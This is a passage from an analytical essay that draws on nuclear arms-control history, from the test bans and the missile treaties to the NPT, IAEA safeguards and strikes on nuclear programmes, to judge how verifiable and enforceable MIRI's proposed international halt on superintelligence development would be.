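It is weaker evidence against an agreement not to test. Such an agreement would not have required Stalin to trust the United States or admit inspectors, two of the main obstacles in 1946. Both countries could have continued secret research, but neither could have tested a weapon without the other finding out. The United States would have risked fairly little by trying. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later argued that the country could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up, relying meanwhile on its atomic bombs. Stalin died four months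 after the American test, though nobody could have planned on that. Mutual restraint was probably out of reach while he lived, but the American government never proposed it to find out.

The attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb is a closer precedent for a halt to superintelligence than the Baruch Plan, because the hydrogen bomb did not yet exist. But a violation of an AI halt would be harder to detect, since a training run leaves nothing like the radioactive debris that other countries can collect after a hydrogen bomb test. A country that has tested one bomb also still has to build an arsenal, whereas MIRI considers even the first superintelligence a danger.

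### How AI researchers use the episode

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss the Baruch Plan treat its failure as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that no rival will think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

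The pessimists can fairly claim that the Soviet Union would not accept rules that kept it behind the United States. But this does not show that rivals can never agree to strict control, because the two sides were extremely unequal in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. By the time of the 1963 test ban, both had large arsenals.

MIRI's proposal would lock in a smaller advantage for the leading country than Baruch's would have. Its ceiling on training would bind the United States and China equally from the start, but companies would keep their existing models, which would favour whichever country is ahead. A Chinese negotiator could object to that much as Gromyko objected to the American stockpile, although a lead of some months is easier to accept than a monopoly. Countries with no advanced models would have a stronger objection.

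Other researchers find the same history encouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, revive the Acheson-Lilienthal report's idea of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that this proposal, which would normally have looked naive, became the official policy of the United States, the country with the most to lose from it.

The plan was a serious proposal, but it was not close to working. Ten governments voted for it, including the United States, but the Soviet Union, whose consent was also essential, did not. Many of the plan's American supporters gave up within months. The scenarios in which Zaidi and Dafoe think it might have succeeded require a very different world, such as one in which the superpowers were equally strong or the Soviet Union accepted junior status. Advocates of an AI halt would also lack some of the advantages that supporters of nuclear control had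 in 1946. Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger, and no private companies were earning money from the bomb.

The consultants' argument against relying on inspection is harder for MIRI to answer than the diplomatic failure. Scher and colleagues' plan would let owners keep their AI chips under monitoring, which is closer to the system the consultants rejected than to the one they proposed. Inspectors would again have to look for methods they had never heard of, which is partly why the plan also restricts research. The consultants may have been too pessimistic, since the international agency founded in 1957 has inspected nationally owned nuclear plants for decades. But its inspectors can measure uranium, while a stolen AI model is a file that anyone can copy.

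## The nuclear test bans and the US-Soviet arms limits

In 1952 Vannevar Bush proposed an agreement not to test hydrogen bombs, and the idea soon gained popular support. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with a force of 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers had predicted. Fallout, the radioactive debris that wind carries away from an explosion, sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles away. One of the crew died. Within a few years scientists were finding strontium-90 from the tests in milk and in children's teeth.

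Tests were also easier to police than bomb production. Inspectors would have had to enter a country's factories to check that it was making no bombs, but other countries could detect an open-air test from outside by collecting the debris it spread. A test ban also promised to slow the arms race, because designers cannot be sure that a new design works without testing it.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

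The difficulty was identifying underground tests. If the rock contains the explosion, no debris escapes and the only sign outside is a tremor, which could also come from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake occurs when two blocks of rock slip past each other, so they produce different mixtures of waves. In the 1950s seismologists could see the difference in large events but often not in small, distant ones.

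Experts from both blocs, meeting in Geneva in the summer of 1958, concluded that about 180 control posts could identify most explosions down to 5 kilotons, a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. American underground tests that autumn gave weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and the United States raised its estimate of that threshold to about 20 kilotons. Physicists then pointed out that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. American scientists confirmed this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, when the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid rock.

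The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958, without a signed agreement, while they negotiated a test ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium so that weapons designers could test small battlefield bombs. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing.

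The Soviet Union resumed testing first, on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would. The United States followed two weeks later, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. By early November Soviet scientists had set off more than 50 bombs, including the largest ever exploded, at about 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to organise, so they must have prepared it during the moratorium. A voluntary AI pause that left the chips in place and unmonitored would likewise allow a country to prepare to resume development during the pause.

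### Twenty inspections or three

The negotiators agreed fairly early that instruments alone would leave some tremors unexplained and that on-site inspections would be needed, but they argued for years about how many to allow. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States proposed 20. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in spies, and two months later they walked out of the three-power talks after 353 meetings.

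Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, reopened the subject in December 1962 with a letter to Kennedy that accepted some inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven inspections, and the Soviets were again offering two or three.

That small gap partly reflected a disagreement about who would run the system. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, drawn from the official American record, describes Soviet opposition to a worldwide detection network under a single administrator. Moscow wanted a three-man body instead. Khrushchev often said that anything above three visits a year was close to spying, and Kennedy's own officials could not agree on how many they needed. Western governments also worried that a deal without rigorous checks would set a bad precedent for later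 treaties, according to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections.

In July 1963 Khrushchev indicated that he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests. That removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil, and the negotiators in Moscow finished in 12 days, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the country.

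### What the 1963 treaty slowed

By the usual count, the superpowers exploded about twice as many bombs after the treaty as before it.

| State | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 on | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 | 1990 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 | 1991 |
| France | 9 | 201 | 1996 |
| China | 0 | 45 | 1996 |

The American military chiefs demanded and got an active underground testing programme in return for supporting the treaty. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, concludes that the treaty did little to slow the growth of arsenals, though it did address worldwide alarm about fallout.

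The treaty worked very well against fallout. The three signatories never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign, but France stopped atmospheric tests after 1974 and China after 1980, and no country has conducted one since. Some underground explosions leaked debris across borders, in breach of the treaty, but neither superpower treated this as a reason to leave. The treaty also limited the size of tests in practice, because very large bombs are hard to contain underground. The biggest American underground test, in 1971, was about 5 megatons.

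The 1963 test ban covered only the tests that countries could verify, and the weapons laboratories continued testing underground. The naval powers had similarly competed in cruisers after limiting battleships, but in 1963 the signatories knew about the gap before they signed.

A second treaty, in 1974, capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* notes that it was still stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Much of the apparent cheating came from faulty measurement. American analysts had calibrated their estimates to the Nevada test site, but the hard rock under the main Soviet site carries shock waves better, so Soviet bombs looked larger than they were. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty came into force two years later. The treaty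 is a good precedent for MIRI's ceiling on training compute, but it suggests that a numerical ceiling causes disputes until both sides trust the same measurements.

### The comprehensive ban of 1996

After the Cold War the nuclear powers stopped testing one by one and negotiated a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. India blocked the treaty at the disarmament conference in Geneva, where every member had a veto. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

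The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has a much better detection system than anyone had in 1963. Most of its 337 planned stations and laboratories are running. Seismometers detect tremors, underwater microphones and air-pressure sensors pick up blasts, and filters sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The designers aimed to detect an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and in many places the network can detect smaller ones. It detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was probably below a kiloton, and a station in northern Canada later found traces of radioactive xenon from the test.

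But the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by all 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors, which gives each of them a veto. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Republican senators argued that it would hamper work on the American arsenal and that adversaries would cheat undetected.

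States have mostly behaved as if the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Nobody has confirmed a test by any other country since 1996.

Work on the weapons continued. American laboratories check ageing warheads with supercomputers, giant lasers and experiments that use plutonium but stop short of a chain reaction. They are now designing a new warhead, the W93, which they intend to field without an explosive test. A country with data from more than a thousand explosions can do this far more easily than a newcomer. The ban therefore restricted the leading powers less than it would have in 1958, which is probably part of why they have kept it.

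### The dispute over very small tests

In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and constantly does so without explosions. The energy secretary denied that any explosive test was planned, and the Council on Foreign Relations found that none had taken place by late September 2026. In *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Lederer (2026) reported that Russia had also threatened to resume testing.

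Since early 2026 the United States has accused China of conducting a 10-ton nuclear test in June 2020, which China denies. The alleged yield is a hundredth of what the monitoring network was built to detect. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the available seismic data inconclusive, since they cannot show whether the tremor came from a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. The treaty allows short-notice inspections to settle such questions, but only once it is in force.

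The US mission to the UN drew a broader conclusion in October 2026, calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). That is unfair to the treaty as a whole, because the network would detect the kind of test that proves a new hydrogen bomb, and a designer learns much less from a 10-ton explosion. In May the United States itself had joined Britain and France in proposing talks on how to detect tests of any size.

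The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibited even the smallest underground tests, which are hard to detect, and the United States has since accused Russia of conducting them, an accusation that nobody can prove or disprove. A ban on AI research that covered small experiments would create the same problem. States might comply, but a government that wanted to leave could always claim that its rival was cheating.

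### From satellites to inspectors

Alongside the test bans, Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on the missiles and bombers that would carry the weapons.

| Treaty | Limit | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) and SALT II (1979) | Numbers of missile launchers, later bombers too | Satellites and other national technical means | SALT I expired in 1977. The US never ratified SALT II and dropped its limits in 1986 |
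| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | National technical means | The US withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections of bases, destruction sites and factory gates | The US withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Data exchanges and inspections | Expired in 2009 |
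| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each | Data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026 |

The early limits again applied to what each side could observe. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. SALT I froze the number of launchers, and both countries put several warheads on each of their missiles. Each side's stock of long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

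Satellites could still detect some violations. In 1983 American intelligence spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in a place where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach for years, admitted it in 1989 and pulled the radar down.

Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three inspections a year, but from 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev's government let American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and watch its gate around the clock. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and ask to see its front end. The hosts covered the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Inspectors made 328 visits before the pandemic stopped them in 2020.

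This is evidence that great powers will sometimes open secret sites to each other. But it took a change of leadership in Moscow, and better detection technology alone would not have been enough. Woolf observes that the deep cuts came as relations improved, when both governments had decided that they needed fewer weapons and used treaties to fix the lower numbers. That fits Costlow's view of the Washington Naval Treaty, but the missile treaties were still useful, because each side could disarm with more confidence when it could count what the other was destroying.

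### After New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Kroenig and Marine (2026) write in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* that this left nuclear arsenals without enforceable limits for the first time since the 1970s.

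President Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump refused, and his secretary of state called for a new kind of agreement that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Russia blames Washington for the lapse. But its ambassador in Geneva conceded in July that the United States was not yet talking about adding warheads, according to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), a report for a Russian state broadcaster. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have expired in August.

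On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept a ceiling on its warheads. It has more than 600, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports one small sign of movement in Xi's statement, which left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

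The US-Soviet nuclear limits suited two countries of roughly equal strength and became harder to renew once one of them worried about a third country. A two-country agreement on AI could later face the same problem.

### How far the record helps a halt

MIRI's earlier treaty draft cites the 1963 ban and START next to its own ceiling on AI training. Advocates can fairly say that enemies with thousands of warheads aimed at each other stopped a kind of nuclear testing their generals wanted to continue, and that most of them have since stopped all testing under a treaty that is not in force. The test bans show that a halt does not require friendly relations between the parties, since the 1963 treaty came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

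Critics reply that the arms race went on. States moved their tests underground and then did much of the work on computers. Some bombs needed no test. The United States had never exploded the design it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s without testing one. A test ban controls a step in improving weapons that states can often skip.

A ban on large training runs would be stronger in this respect, because the training run produces the system. It would also give inspectors more time. A seismic station detects a nuclear test after the bomb has exploded, but a large training run takes weeks or months, so others could in principle find and stop it partway through.

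It is easier to find a data centre than to check what its chips are doing. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher says that one H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. But inspectors cannot tell from the power draw whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that they could not easily be used together for training, or rerunning samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. Both methods are at an early stage and need access to the site or its records. An AI treaty that relied only on outside observation would therefore be weaker than the 1963 ban.

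Scher also calls the ban on research one of the plan's weak points, because it looks hard to verify. If AI negotiators behave as the test ban negotiators did in 1963, they will agree on the largest data centres and leave out research and small clusters. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, though partial, largely ended fallout, which was a harm in itself. A partial ban on AI development would achieve less, because it would delay superintelligence only until better algorithms made up for the missing compute.

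The short lives of the missile treaties are also a problem for a halt meant to last decades. START I ran its full fifteen years, and New START replaced it with lower limits. But the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years and New START about fifteen, and each time a government gave up the limits when it thought it would be better off without them. Scher argues that AI is different because a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its builders along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have much less reason to leave a halt, but one that thought its own engineers could control the system would see the same advantage in leaving that the United States saw when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

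## The nuclear nonproliferation regime

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over limits on their own nuclear weapons but agreed much more easily that other countries should have none. They drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. Governments have since added inspections, export controls and security guarantees. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that humanity has done "a pretty good job" of managing nuclear proliferation, and suggests that another eighty years without superintelligence might be enough.

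### The bargain of 1968

Under the treaty, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not pass them on or help others make them. Every other member promises never to build or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these members have a right to civil nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

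The treaty is openly unequal, which is one reason India refused to sign. Most governments accepted it anyway, many because they feared a neighbour's bomb more than they wanted their own, and some because they hoped for cheap reactors, though nuclear power later spread less than its promoters expected. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, and about 190 states now belong.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, say the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained by keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance would look like.

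### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that members without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise. Each state first declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every plant that handles it. Plant operators then keep accounts, and for each part of a plant they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

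The discrepancy is rarely zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks in pipes. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a one matters. They use the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the figures from the agency's glossary: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share.

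Inspectors then visit to compare the accounts with what is at the plant. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples, and leave cameras and seals that show tampering. If a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium goes missing, they aim to find out within a month, because a state that had prepared could turn it into a weapon in about that time. For low-enriched uranium, they aim to find out within a year.

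The accounts are least reliable at the biggest plants. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there rely more on cameras and seals. Some critics also think the thresholds are too high. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the agency should cut its thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current levels.

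If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the agency's board of 35 states, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency cannot punish anyone itself. It supplies information, and other governments decide how to respond.

For twenty years inspectors mainly checked the material that states had declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that the country had been secretly enriching uranium on a large scale while belonging to the NPT. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency visited regularly.

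In 1997 the agency's board responded with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also report on uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and enrichment research that uses no nuclear material. They must admit inspectors on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for buildings on a site where inspectors are already working. Inspectors can wipe surfaces for dust, and may be able to tell from a few particles how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

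The protocol is voluntary. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency applied safeguards in 190 states that year, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

MIRI wants similar checks on AI chips. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them, while plutonium in a processing plant is often a liquid or a powder. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year, whereas the number of chips that counts as significant would fall by two thirds every year if algorithms improve at the rate MIRI assumes, unless governments also managed to stop research on algorithms.

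### Export controls and security guarantees

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which goods to sell only under safeguards. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added controls on dual-use goods such as precision machine tools and began requiring customers to put all their nuclear plants under inspection.

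These controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but did not block every way of getting one. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's programme. He then ran a smuggling network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until American and British intelligence exposed it in 2003 and 2004. In 2008 the suppliers also exempted India, which had never joined the NPT, from their own rule requiring full inspection.

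Security guarantees reduced the demand for bombs. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea, Australia and its NATO allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons. In the 1970s it used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on American support to press them to give up their work towards a bomb.

Weaker security promises have a poor record. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in exchange for assurances, signed in 1994, that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders. Ukraine did not have full control of the warheads, but Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022 still gave other governments a reason to doubt such a trade. A country asked to give up its AI chips in return for a promise of protection would probably consider what happened to Ukraine.

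### Who built the bomb and who stopped

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that, unless diplomacy succeeded, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time, and there are nine today. China became the fifth in 1964, and the states discussed below built their weapons later.

| State | First weapon or test | Relation to the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Probably about 1967; never officially confirmed | Never joined |
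| India | Tested in 1974 and 1998 | Never joined |
| South Africa | Six bombs, completed by 1989 | Dismantled them, then joined in 1991 |
| Pakistan | Able to build one by the late 1980s; tested in 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | Tested in 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, so the gap between his figure and today's does not measure what the NPT achieved. The number of governments that started nuclear weapons programmes and then stopped is a better measure. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 such programmes, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil and Argentina, among others, did some of the work before giving up.

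Ten states have built a bomb, counting South Africa, so about a quarter to a third of the programmes on Maas's list succeeded. But the list includes governments that did little more than commission a study. Political scientists who count only serious efforts to build a weapon usually find twenty or fewer, which means that about half of those efforts succeeded.

### Why most of them stopped

Good evidence supports several explanations. In a 2016 statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that joining the NPT made states less likely to seek nuclear weapons. They tried to account for the objection that states with little interest in these weapons are the most willing to renounce them.

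Other scholars give more credit to American pressure. Gene Gerzhoy has argued that West Germany renounced the bomb partly because Washington threatened to withdraw its protection. Nicholas Miller found that American sanctions work best as a threat. Governments that depend on American trade and aid mostly do not start weapons programs, and those that do have already decided they can withstand sanctions, so the sanctions Washington does impose look like failures.

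Jacques Hymans argues that many nuclear weapons programmes since the 1970s went badly because rulers bullied their scientists and appointed loyalists to run complex projects. Maas likewise lists cost, political instability and bureaucratic infighting among the causes of restraint, and finds only a few cases where concern about risk or treaty commitments seems to have been decisive.

These causes reinforced one another, so it is hard to say what the NPT would have achieved alone. Inspectors produced evidence that allies could use to apply pressure, and export controls gave badly run programmes more time to fail. An AI halt could also use pressure and export controls, but it could rely less on incompetence and lack of money, because some private companies already have the people and equipment to train very advanced models. Maas also notes that technologies are easier to abandon when they earn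 nothing until the end of a long development. That was true of the bomb, but AI companies can sell each model they build on the way to superintelligence.

### North Korea

As early as 1992, IAEA inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

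The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon in 1994. Its defence secretary, William Perry, later said the government had been prepared to risk a war. But Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and General Gary Luck warned, "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south." (Osirak was an Iraqi reactor that Israel had bombed.) Diplomats then made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

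That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. It is now thought to have around 50 bombs.

Inspectors had missed a secret programme in Iraq, but they found the problem in North Korea fourteen years before its first nuclear test. Other governments could not agree on an acceptable way to stop it, and better verification would not have solved that disagreement. The freeze did hold back North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years.

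### Bombing reactors in Iraq and Syria

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written before the recent strikes on Iran, reports that states have attacked nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Many of these attacks took place during wider wars. The most famous attack between countries not at war with each other came on 7 June 1981, when eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up.

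Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, disputes the belief that the raid on the Osiraq reactor kept the bomb from Saddam Hussein. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and estimates of its yearly output ranged from 1 kg (the CIA) to 8 kg (Israel). To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there constantly, and France could have cut off the fuel.

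After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein released the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and began running the nuclear programme in secret. It grew from 400 scientists to 7,000. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that membership would help Iraq deceive its enemies.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, gives the attack a little more credit because it forced Iraq onto a slower route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. But the attack also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, and ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter dates Saddam's order for a weapon to 1979, so he and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how serious Iraq's effort was before the attack. They agree that the attack increased Iraq's long-term commitment to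 getting a bomb.

The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's nuclear programme. American bombers missed some plants because nobody in Washington knew they existed, but inspectors later found and dismantled them. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it was again working on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks earlier, the IAEA's head had told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and American investigators later confirmed that it had ended in 1991. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the war and the violence that followed. Governments enforcing an AI halt could likewise go to war over a data centre they wrongly believed was violating it.

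The most successful attack on a nuclear programme was Israel's destruction of a secret Syrian reactor in September 2007. Syria bulldozed the ruins and never rebuilt, and few governments complained. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main site whose loss would cripple the programme. None of the states without nuclear weapons that suffered such attacks was a democracy. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, but decided that the military consequences would be too severe.

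This gives little support for using force to make the leading AI countries comply with a halt, because the United States and China are both nuclear powers with many data centres. The record gives more support to threats against a smaller state with few sites. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz's review also covers, nevertheless want rival powers to deter one another by threatening to attack AI infrastructure.

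### Iran from the 2015 deal to the 2026 war

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspections, a referral to the Security Council and years of sanctions led to a deal in 2015, in which Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. That stockpile contained more than ten times the amount of uranium-235 that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as potentially enough for one bomb.

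On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. American bombers joined the attack on 22 June. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

MIRI's researchers cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for enforcement by force. It plainly is one, but whether it worked is much less clear. According to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), the strike set the programme back and stopped enrichment to near weapons grade, but materials and technology that Iran would need for a bomb survived. Iran also shut inspectors out of the bombed sites.

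The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during nuclear talks. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states export much of the world's oil. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, and on 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum. In it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran repeated its promise never to build a bomb and agreed in principle to dilute its enriched uranium, at a minimum, on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end sanctions, and negotiators had an extendable 60 days to reach a full agreement.

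Fighting resumed within two weeks of the announcement, but the negotiators kept meeting. The two governments soon disagreed about inspections too. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported in June that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected his staff to visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran insisted that visits would have to wait for a final deal.

In October, Iran rejected the American reply to its latest proposal as inadequate, and both sides threatened new attacks, according to *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (Arms Control Association, 2026). *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that on 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vice President Vance from the negotiations to domestic issues. Vance had blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in that month's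 elections.

The IAEA still does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency has also seen regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where it believes Iran keeps much of its highly enriched uranium. In the three months to mid-November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station, and the enriched uranium had been unaccounted for since the first strikes.

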